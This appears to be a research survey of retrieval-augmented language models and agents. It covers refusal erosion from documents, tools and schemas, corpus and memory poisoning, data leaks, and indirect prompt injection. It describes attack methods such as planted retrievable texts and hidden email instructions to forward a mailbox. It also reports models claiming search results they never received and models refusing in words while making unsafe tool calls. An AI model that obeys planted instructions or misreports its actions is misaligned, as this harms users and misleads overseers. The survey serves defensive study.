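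With the normal tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24.4% of these unanswerable questions on average. With the explanation, they declined 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The two Qwen models account for much of this improvement. Haiku declined 80.3% of the questions that needed several facts but only 34.2% of the simpler ones.

The wording of the message affected how often models declined to answer. On average, the same three models declined 79.5% of the time after a bare error code, and 92.5% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Returning the usual passages with a low-confidence warning had almost no effect, with 29.2% declining. Search-R1, a model trained to search using rewards for exact answers, almost never declined. In most of its wrong answers after a refused search, its reasoning described search results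 it had never received.

The tool barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer, raising it from 1.4% to 3.2% of the questions. They answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions without any supporting passage. Telling them in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence raised the share they declined to 17.3%.

For Opus 5.5, though, that instruction mostly removed correct answers. Averaged over the two sets of questions, the model declined to answer about 19 points more often, while correct answers from memory fell by 16 points and wrong answers by only 4. A law firm that needs every answer to rest on its own files may still prefer this, but someone asking general questions would lose more correct answers than wrong ones.

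The large improvements also depend on recognising failed searches perfectly, which is the hard part for models that respond to the tool. The researchers could do this because they knew which questions were unanswerable. A realistic detector based on search scores raised Qwen3-8B's rate of declining to answer only from about 14% to 26%. A stricter one, which used a language model to judge the passages, raised it to about 55% but also triggered refusals on more than a quarter of the answerable questions.

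### Legal research and news

Products built on retrieval make the same kinds of error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools searched professional legal databases, and their vendors had advertised them as avoiding or greatly reducing invented answers. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval helped, but the error rate was still high for legal work. The models behind these products have since changed, so the figures aren't reliable estimates for current versions.

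In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major errors of accuracy in 20%. News is hard for retrieval because the facts change quickly and older articles on the same story are effective distractors.

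*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial retrieval products, including one from CustomGPT.ai, which Do Rosario runs. The largest source of error was answering from the model's weights when the documents lacked the answer. The products did this between 0% and 98% of the time, depending on their policy. Wrong answers with retrieved sources attached were much rarer, at about 2% of answers for every product. A buyer should therefore test a product with questions that its documents can't answer as well as ones they can.

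### Citations that exist and citations that support

A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. Checking that a link works or that a court case exists catches invented sources, but not this error. Magesh and colleagues counted both errors as failures, because a lawyer who relies on a real case for something it doesn't establish is still wrong. Sourati and colleagues found a subtler version in documents with charts and tables, where Gemini models often cited the correct page but gave the wrong value from it. A reader can catch this only by comparing the claim with the cited passage.

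Even a citation that supports the claim may not show where the answer came from. A model can answer from its weights and then attach a document that happens to agree. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an estimate from one earlier study that up to 57% of citations in retrieval systems are unfaithful in this sense, though this is an upper figure and not a typical rate. The difference may not matter to a reader who only wants to verify a fact, but it does matter if the document later changes, because the model may keep giving the old answer and cite the new version. A developer can test for this by editing or removing the cited passage and checking whether the answer changes.

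## How retrieval and tools change refusals without any attacker

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly on example chats in which the model declines a user's request in writing. Products built on these models add documents and tools to the context, and since 2025 several research groups have tested whether the models still refuse. In their main experiments, a user openly asks for something harmful, with no planted documents, and the researchers compare the model's behaviour with and without the added material. Most of the groups used other models to judge whether an answer was harmful, and such judges often disagree.

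### Harmful questions and ordinary Wikipedia passages

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered them once from its weights alone and once with five paragraphs that a BM25 keyword search had found in English Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the documents, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from 7 of the study's 16 categories of harm to all 16. Results were almost the same with instructions to rely only on the documents as with instructions to use the model's own knowledge as well.

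The documents rarely contained the harmful information. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a paragraph with a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones, which gives an overall rate of:

0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%

The second term makes up 81.8% of the total. An unsafe document was four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer, but such documents were too rare to explain the increase. The 5.3% may be somewhat low, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if two judge models agreed. But the judges would have had to miss a great many unsafe paragraphs to reverse the result.

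An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when they had safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a passage on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its weights, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. A single paragraph was enough to change some models' behaviour, and more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely.

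Adding safe documents raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.7%, but raised GPT-4o's from 3.6% to 11.4%. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2% because it was poor at using the documents. It often concluded that they had nothing relevant when they did, so it missed harmful information as well as harmless information. When given harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, Gemma declined 22.2% of them and got only 42.5% right, while the other ten models declined less than 5% and got at least 63% right. Claude's low rate is more reassuring than Gemma's, because Claude also had the highest score on the harmless questions.

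### Separating the topic from the answer

In that experiment, adding documents made the context longer, moved it closer to the harmful topic, and sometimes supplied the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, varied these three things separately. They had a Claude model write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 346 of them. Each model received the questions with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on harmless subjects.

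All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. With documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it wrote that they lacked the information and then answered from its weights.

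The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured this separately from whether the judges considered an answer harmful.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic only | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
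| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On-topic documents led Qwen to give more answers that the judges called harmful, but hardly more correct ones.

The results with random documents are evidence against the idea that any added text erodes safety. But some of that apparent safety again reflects inability. The models often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was harmful. This kind of refusal offers no protection once the search finds a document that contains the information.

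The on-topic results seem to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that safe documents cause most of the harm, but the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts, which the models could rarely supply from their weights, so there was little knowledge for an on-topic document to draw out. They also left out requests for harmful writing and specialised advice. An and colleagues included categories such as disinformation and political campaigning, where a model can write harmful text without knowing any particular fact.

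In a third comparison, *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and scored answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 2.66 after fetching a relevant page and 1.72 after fetching an irrelevant one. Even relevant pages that argued against the harmful behaviour, for instance with safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25.

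This study and *RAG-Safety-Bench* agree well where they overlap. Pages opposing the behaviour raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, but had no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Relevant context therefore erodes safety by an amount that depends heavily on the model, and the claim that context alone erodes it is too broad. Nawal and colleagues also found that masking the topic's keywords in a warning page restored refusals. This suggests that the page cues harmful knowledge already in the weights, much as a retrieved passage cued Hemingway's book titles in Lewis and colleagues' system.

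Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only five small open models, because asking commercial models such questions would have broken the vendors' terms. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models. Pages opposing the behaviour raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61.

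*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which untrusted documents can make a model decline a harmless request. A developer who measures only refusals of harmful requests would not notice this.

### Agents that run their own searches

A search agent also has instructions to find information and report back. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models in plain chat with agents built on the same models. On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, the models refused 84% of requests on average in chat, 63% as agents searching Wikipedia and 61% as agents searching the web. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent with many tools, which refused 79% of the harmful prompts in another set, compared with 97% for a chat baseline.

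The amount and quality of the retrieved material had little effect on refusals. With Llama 3.2-3B, most of the drop in refusals occurred with one retrieved document, and allowing several rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered them only slightly more. Better search queries, which roughly tripled the share of relevant documents found, neither restored refusals nor reduced them further. But the agents differed from the chat models in their instructions, tools and documents, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these caused the drop.

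Refusal rates fell less in larger models when they worked as agents. On SafeArena, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, refused 82% of requests in chat and 24% as a Wikipedia agent. The 27-billion version refused 91% in chat and 70% as an agent. The gap persisted at every size, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but it was 58 percentage points in the smallest model and 21 in the 27-billion version. Results from very small models therefore probably overstate the drop in large ones.

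Developers also train models to search, and this training could itself weaken refusals. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen and Llama models for answering ordinary questions correctly with a search tool. When they then made plain harmful requests, the models refused about as strongly as before the training, often replacing the harmful request with a harmless search. However, although the Llama model's written answers looked safe, it still sent harmful queries to the web in 57.1% of cases.

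### The format of tool descriptions

The harness normally describes each tool to the model in a schema, which is structured text with nested fields for the tool's name, its purpose and the type of each input. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced part of the safety loss to this format. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat, but 3% of the same requests when the researchers added a role description, instructions for using tools and the tool descriptions.

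To find out which addition mattered, they measured a signal inside the model. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the input at one layer of the network. The refusal direction r is the difference between the average h for harmful requests and the average h for harmless ones:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The refusal score of a new request is then s = (h · r) / ‖r‖. The researchers calculated how often a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means the score separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing.

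For Llama, this value was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the full agent context, and adding the tool descriptions caused the largest drop. Padding the chat prompt to the same length left it at 0.92, so length was not the main cause. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.89, while keeping the schema but replacing the words with nonsense gave only 0.78. This suggests that the format matters more than what the tools do, and two other open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues think that training on tool use may have taught models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

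They tested this by subtracting the schema's average effect from Llama's internal state without changing the prompt. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, which is good evidence that the format contributes to the behaviour. Subtracting more of it mostly produced unreadable output.

A weaker refusal signal only partly explains unsafe tool calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that the signal weakened in four of five open models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13–34% of the unsafe tool calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. When an unsafe call was eliminated, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one.

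### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often a model refuses a request in chat but carries out a matching request with tools. They wrote matched prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions that software could recognise in a tool call, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. Their main measure is:

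divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The table shows the results for ordinary prompts and the effect of a system prompt with explicit safety rules.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all system prompts | Divergence, neutral system prompt | Divergence, safety system prompt |
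|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The highest figure in the study, 66%, is for Qwen3-14B when the prompt also put adversarial pressure on the model. For plain requests, the range is 10–52%. Wording may explain part of even this gap, because the tool prompts named specific tools to use and the chat prompts did not. The researchers recorded the tool calls but did not run them. Command R7B's low divergence is less impressive than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

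A model can refuse and act in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests with a link to a relevant web page, and recorded whether the models fetched it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal. Someone who read only the reply would think the model had done nothing. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but if the tool call had sent a payment or a message, it would already have gone out.

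A model that rarely uses the tool can still give harmful answers. In the same experiment, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but 67.2% of its answers were harmful, because it mostly answered from its weights. A safety test therefore has to check both the tool calls and the text.

### Why refusals weaken

Having the answer in a retrieved document explains many of the unsafe responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, every model gave unsafe responses most often when a document contained the answer. But this can't explain the unsafe responses that An and colleagues saw with safe documents. It also can't explain harmful tool calls, since a model makes the call before it receives the result.

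Another explanation is that the task itself encourages the model to finish rather than refuse. An and colleagues suggest that a model asked to summarise sources may stop treating the topic as a safety matter. Nawal and colleagues tested a related idea in their study of web pages. They had the model fetch the page in one turn and gave it the harmful request only in the next, and the average harm score fell from 2.66 to 2.44. An unrelated extra turn produced about a third of that drop, so most of it seems to come from separating the fetch from the request. A model that has already started acting on a harmful request appears less likely to refuse it. The effect is modest, though, and the task can't be enough on its own to increase harm, because the same instructions with irrelevant pages caused no increase.

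The results on tool formats best fit the explanation that safety training covered only chat. Even so, training a model to refuse in chat partly carries over to its tool calls, though unreliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned the seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, with no tool calls in the training data. In three of the models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and all three still used the tool for at least 94% of harmless requests. The other four used the tool much less for harmless requests or produced broken calls. The experiment used one training recipe and one run per model, so a better recipe might do more.

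### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is a safety instruction in the prompt. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it raised the web agents' average refusal rate on SafeArena from 61% to 70%, still well below the 84% in chat. Gupta and colleagues found a large benefit for Gemma and Llama but almost none for Mistral. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a warning in the system prompt, a more restrictive tool description or both reduced harmful calls by 14.2 points on average. With both, the models still made calls for 6–72% of harmful requests. Such instructions take almost no effort to add and are worth including, but a developer can't rely on them alone.

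Filtering pages works poorly because harm often comes from the combination of request and page. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, a safety classifier that saw only the page flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour. Even when given summaries of the pages, the models scored 0.58 points higher than they did without a page. A classifier that read the request and the page together caught 86.1% of harmful pairs and raised no false alarms on 488 harmless ones. It caught only 35% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise, so it was relying mainly on the request. Filtering the final answers removed most of the harmful ones, but had a false-alarm rate of 21–25%.

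Pan and colleagues instead add a check before the agent acts. The same model reads the request with the tool descriptions in plain text and decides whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If not, the normal agent runs with the original schemas. They tested this on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones, using Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Because the two groups are equal in size, the reported accuracy is the average of the success rates on each, so the share of harmless requests handled correctly is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate on harmful requests. With no safeguard, this share is 2 × 60.9 − 23.8 = 98%.

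| Safeguard | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 98% |
| Safety prompt | 42% | 90% |
| Separate check, tools described in schemas | 45% | 85% |
| Separate check, tools described in plain text | 71% | 89% |

The plain-text check refused far more harmful requests than the safety prompt did, and the two disrupted harmless requests about equally often. The check made about one harmless request in eleven go wrong, which is more than the paper's claim of preserved capability suggests. It also adds a model call to each request. The benefit varied between models, and GPT-5.4-mini still failed to refuse 43% of the harmful requests.

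Developers who train their own search models can act earlier, during training. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for search queries whose internal representation moved towards that of harmful queries. In a stress test, the penalty restored the safety of the model's searches to its level before search training, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. It needed no extra training data and only 0.3% more computing. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, which most companies that build on a commercial model don't have.

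## Planted documents, altered memories and leaked data

A user who asks an ordinary question can get a harmful answer if someone else has tampered with the text the model reads. Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a collection so that a model later retrieves and uses them. A planted document can contain commands, which matter most when the model is an agent, but a false statement stated as fact is enough to produce a false answer. A system can also do harm by showing people stored documents they have no right to see.

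### Getting retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a planted text. The retriever must return it for the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer after reading it. For a single text, this means roughly:

P(false answer) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

Both conditions mattered in their tests. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, texts made only to match the question always reached the model but produced the false answer for only 3% of the questions. False passages written without regard to the search reached the model about half the time and produced the false answer for 69% of the questions. Texts made for both purposes produced it for 97%.

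That last figure comes from a test on Google's PaLM 2 in which the attacker planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million. The attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model, but other conditions made the attack easier. The system retrieved exactly five texts per question, so the planted ones could fill the context and leave no room for a correct passage. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts. The attacker also knew the questions in advance, each question had one short factual answer, and the system had no reranker.

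Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the original code with GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the test after adding 5 or 30 correct texts per question to the collection. The table shows the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer.

| Question set | Texts in the collection | Original result, PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini | With 5 correct texts added | With 30 added |
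|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 81% | 30% | 8% |

In the test that gave 62%, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted texts, and it often failed to write convincing ones. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate against the same system rose to 84%, so the fall from 97% to 62% doesn't show that newer models are harder to fool. Of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared, though, a Claude model resisted markedly better than the rest.

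The much larger fall after adding correct texts is consistent with an observation in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that the original attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than correct ones. But Zhang and colleagues began every text they added with the exact target question, which made those texts unusually easy to find. A real collection is unlikely to hold 30 passages that open with the user's own words, so the 3% is about as artificial as the 97%. A newer attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks* also remained more effective on Natural Questions, at 50% with 5 correct texts and 20% with 30.

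Planted text can suppress an answer as well as replace it. One method in the same benchmark made the system reply that it didn't know for 87% of the target questions, but this rate also fell to 5% or less once the collection contained more correct texts.

### What a realistic pipeline changes

Many deployed systems split documents into chunks and rerank the results, and both steps can disrupt a planted document. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 86–93% of the time on Natural Questions with a simple retriever, but 12–15% of the time with chunking and reranking. An attack designed for such pipelines succeeded 92–96% of the time, although it assumed that the attacker could practise on a similar reranker. The chunks in these tests were at most 512 characters long, less than half the length of a typical 300-token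 chunk. Longer chunks are more likely to keep a planted passage whole, so *PoisonedRAG* may do better in practice than it did here.

*Confundo* (2026), which proposes another attack of this kind, describes the practical effect of earlier ones as "far more limited" than it first appears. It also warns that a company that tests its system with a weak attack may conclude that the system is safe.

An attack can succeed with fewer planted documents than the original five. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports success rates of 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO with a single planted document. However, it used samples of the collections, so fewer genuine passages competed with the planted one.

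Measured attack success also depends on the scoring method. Many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and gave the retrieval results to Llama-3-8B. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but a judge model found that only 35 endorsed it and another 9 were uncertain. Zou and colleagues checked their results by hand and found little difference between the two measures. Their system asked for short answers and usually had five planted texts in its context, so its responses were less likely to discuss a contradiction.

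### The search as a barrier

Planted text that is not tuned for search can easily fail the first condition. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tried 100 questions on each of 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Their untuned text never reached the top five results, partly because it was a general command unrelated to the questions. The untuned false passages in Zou and colleagues' test were on topic and were retrieved about half the time.

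Chang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can overcome the barrier by tuning the planted text. A single tuned text reached the top five results almost every time on most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time on the hardest ones. Tuning cost as little as 21 cents per target question with a commercial embedding model. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer.

Planted texts got through less often when the collection held more relevant material, but the collection's size made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured competition by how similar the question was to the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. On MS-MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for questions where the planted text got through and 0.82 where it didn't. Even a collection of millions of documents can therefore be easy to attack on a question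 that few of them address.

Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings, so their results don't cover hybrid search or rerankers. Text tuned for one embedding model also often failed on another. For example, text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time with OpenAI's embeddings. An attacker probably needs to know or guess which embedding model the target uses.

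Newer language models don't make the second condition much harder to meet. In Chang and colleagues' test, one false text swayed 58% of the answers LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, gave on Natural Questions. The much newer models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment almost always adopted a lone false statement. A deployed system therefore gets much of its protection from the search and from correct documents that compete with the false one.

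### Planted pages on the open web

A chatbot that searches the web draws on a collection that anyone can add to. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

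In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited specific Pravda articles as sources, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The material can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites. It also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. Those answers did not mention the link to Russia, even when their other sources described it.

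Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to a summary by the Australian university UTS (2025), only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The same article describes an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

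Alyukov and colleagues attributed the references they found to data voids (topics with little credible coverage) and found little evidence that Russia had deliberately "groomed" the models. Their study and NewsGuard's were both small and used different prompts, so the gap between a third and 5% is weak evidence about whether chatbots improved between the tests.

The two explanations are compatible, as Ridl, a publication about Russia, argues. A data void is a question with weak competition in Chang and colleagues' sense, so a propaganda page can reach the top of the results without special tuning. A publisher could also seek out such gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes this strategy in earlier research on hostile states. Testing chatbots' answers can show that a void let a false page through, but not why someone published the page.

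These tests also don't establish how the material reached the models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes it as part of their training data, but a link to a specific article is better evidence of a web search than of training. Running the same prompts with search turned off would help to distinguish the two. The remedy depends on which it was, because reliable new coverage can displace a false page from search results within days but can't change a model's existing weights.

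### Memories that outlast the session

Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such notes, describes the process in symbols. If Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session and xₜ is the user's new request, the system retrieves:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where ρ is the memory system's retrieval step. A web page that the assistant reads in session 3 can affect what it writes into M₃. Any session from the fourth onwards can then retrieve the false note, even if the page has disappeared. Suppose a note has a 10% chance of affecting any one session, independently of the others. The chance that it affects at least one of the next 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The assistant may also write new notes based on the false one, and these remain if the user deletes only the original.

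A false memory can also look more trustworthy than the web page it came from. A model may be able to tell that a web page is outside text, but a saved note can look like something the user asked the assistant to remember. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about a user that they could later retrieve and use. Warnings in the prompt gave inconsistent protection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against planted commands only partly cover attacks on memory.

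Companies already try to influence AI assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a favourable note about a company in the assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Clicking a link, such as a "Summarize with AI" button, opened an assistant with a request already filled in for both the summary and the note. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Some had used free tools promoted as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

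Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier reports of the problem in its own Copilot. The findings therefore show that businesses want to do this and can do it cheaply, but not how many users have altered memories. Most assistants let users check their saved notes and delete them.

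Agents that store solved tasks as examples for later ones face a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks designed for document collections worked on such agents with few changes, because the agents also pick examples by similarity to the new task. A bad entry can change how the agent carries out a task as well as what it tells the user.

### Answers that reveal stored documents

A model can repeat any stored text that retrieval puts in its context. Zhang and colleagues list three main kinds of attack on retrieval systems, one of which uses questions designed to extract confidential information. Telling the model to keep the documents secret makes disclosure less likely but can't rule it out. Summaries can leak information too, since a paraphrase of a confidential contract still reveals its terms.

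The mere presence of a document in the collection can be sensitive. For example, a patient file under someone's name in a clinic's system suggests that the person is a patient there. A membership test tries to find out whether a particular document is in the collection by checking whether the system's answers contain details it would be unlikely to produce without that document.

How much such a test reveals depends on what the person running it already knew. Suppose it gives a positive result for 80% of documents that are in the collection and 10% of those that aren't. If the document had an even chance of being there, a positive result raises the probability to:

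(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 89%

If the prior chance was 1%, the same result raises it only to about 7%. The test is therefore much better at confirming a suspicion about one person than at finding members in a long list of names. A document similar to the one in question can also produce a false positive.

The index can leak data even if nobody queries the model. Embeddings preserve enough of a text's meaning that a model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings can reconstruct part of the original. Short passages are easier to recover than long ones, because an embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is. The reconstruction is often incomplete and can contain wrong names or figures, but it may still reveal a diagnosis or a planned merger. Companies should therefore protect embeddings of confidential files as carefully as the files themselves.

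A system can also disclose documents without any attack if it doesn't record who may read them. A company's file store usually keeps a list of permitted readers for each file, but the indexing software often runs under an account that can read everything, and it may save the chunks and embeddings without those lists. If an employee asks about pay in their department, the search can return a salary spreadsheet that they couldn't have opened directly. This can happen even when the retriever finds the best match and the model answers the question accurately.

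Copying the permissions into the index fixes this only while the copy is up to date. Until the software updates the index, an employee who changes teams keeps their old search access, and the text of a deleted file remains searchable. Notes that an assistant saved from the file may remain even longer.

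## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

A planted document can contain instructions as well as false statements. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read while it works for someone else. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Until then, researchers had mostly studied direct prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, for instance to get an answer the model would normally refuse. In the indirect form, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have used the product. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open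 in Microsoft's Edge browser. Bing Chat followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection against hidden instructions, because they may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email or approving a code change. Such a request is harmful only because it came from the wrong person.

### From a planted sentence to an action

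An attack has four steps. Someone places the instruction where a model may read it, such as a web page, an email, a product review or a comment in a program. The system fetches that content. The model treats the sentence as something to do instead of something to report. It then writes a tool call, which the harness runs with the user's permissions. Once the content is in place, the chance of harm is roughly:

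P(harm) ≈ P(fetched) × P(obeyed | fetched) × P(action possible | obeyed)

The first factor can be small when the planted text has to outrank other documents in a search, as it was for Chang and colleagues' untuned commands. Email mostly removes this barrier, because anyone can send a message to a known address and an assistant that sorts the inbox will open it. The last factor depends on the agent's tools and permissions. For example, a model that tries to follow an instruction to send a file will fail if it has no way to send anything.

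Greshake and colleagues observed that stating a goal could be enough for an attacker, because the model could work out what to search for or say. A model that gets better at carrying out tasks can therefore become more useful to an attacker, unless it also gets better at recognising whose task it is doing.

### Why the remedy for databases doesn't carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. Websites send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a careless website pastes a visitor's input into a command, an attacker can type input that the database runs as part of that command. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work.

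The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database handles commands and values differently, and it treats whatever goes in the blank as a value, so the input can never become a command.

A language model doesn't separate instructions from documents, because it processes both as one stream of tokens. David C points out that training a model to prioritize instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

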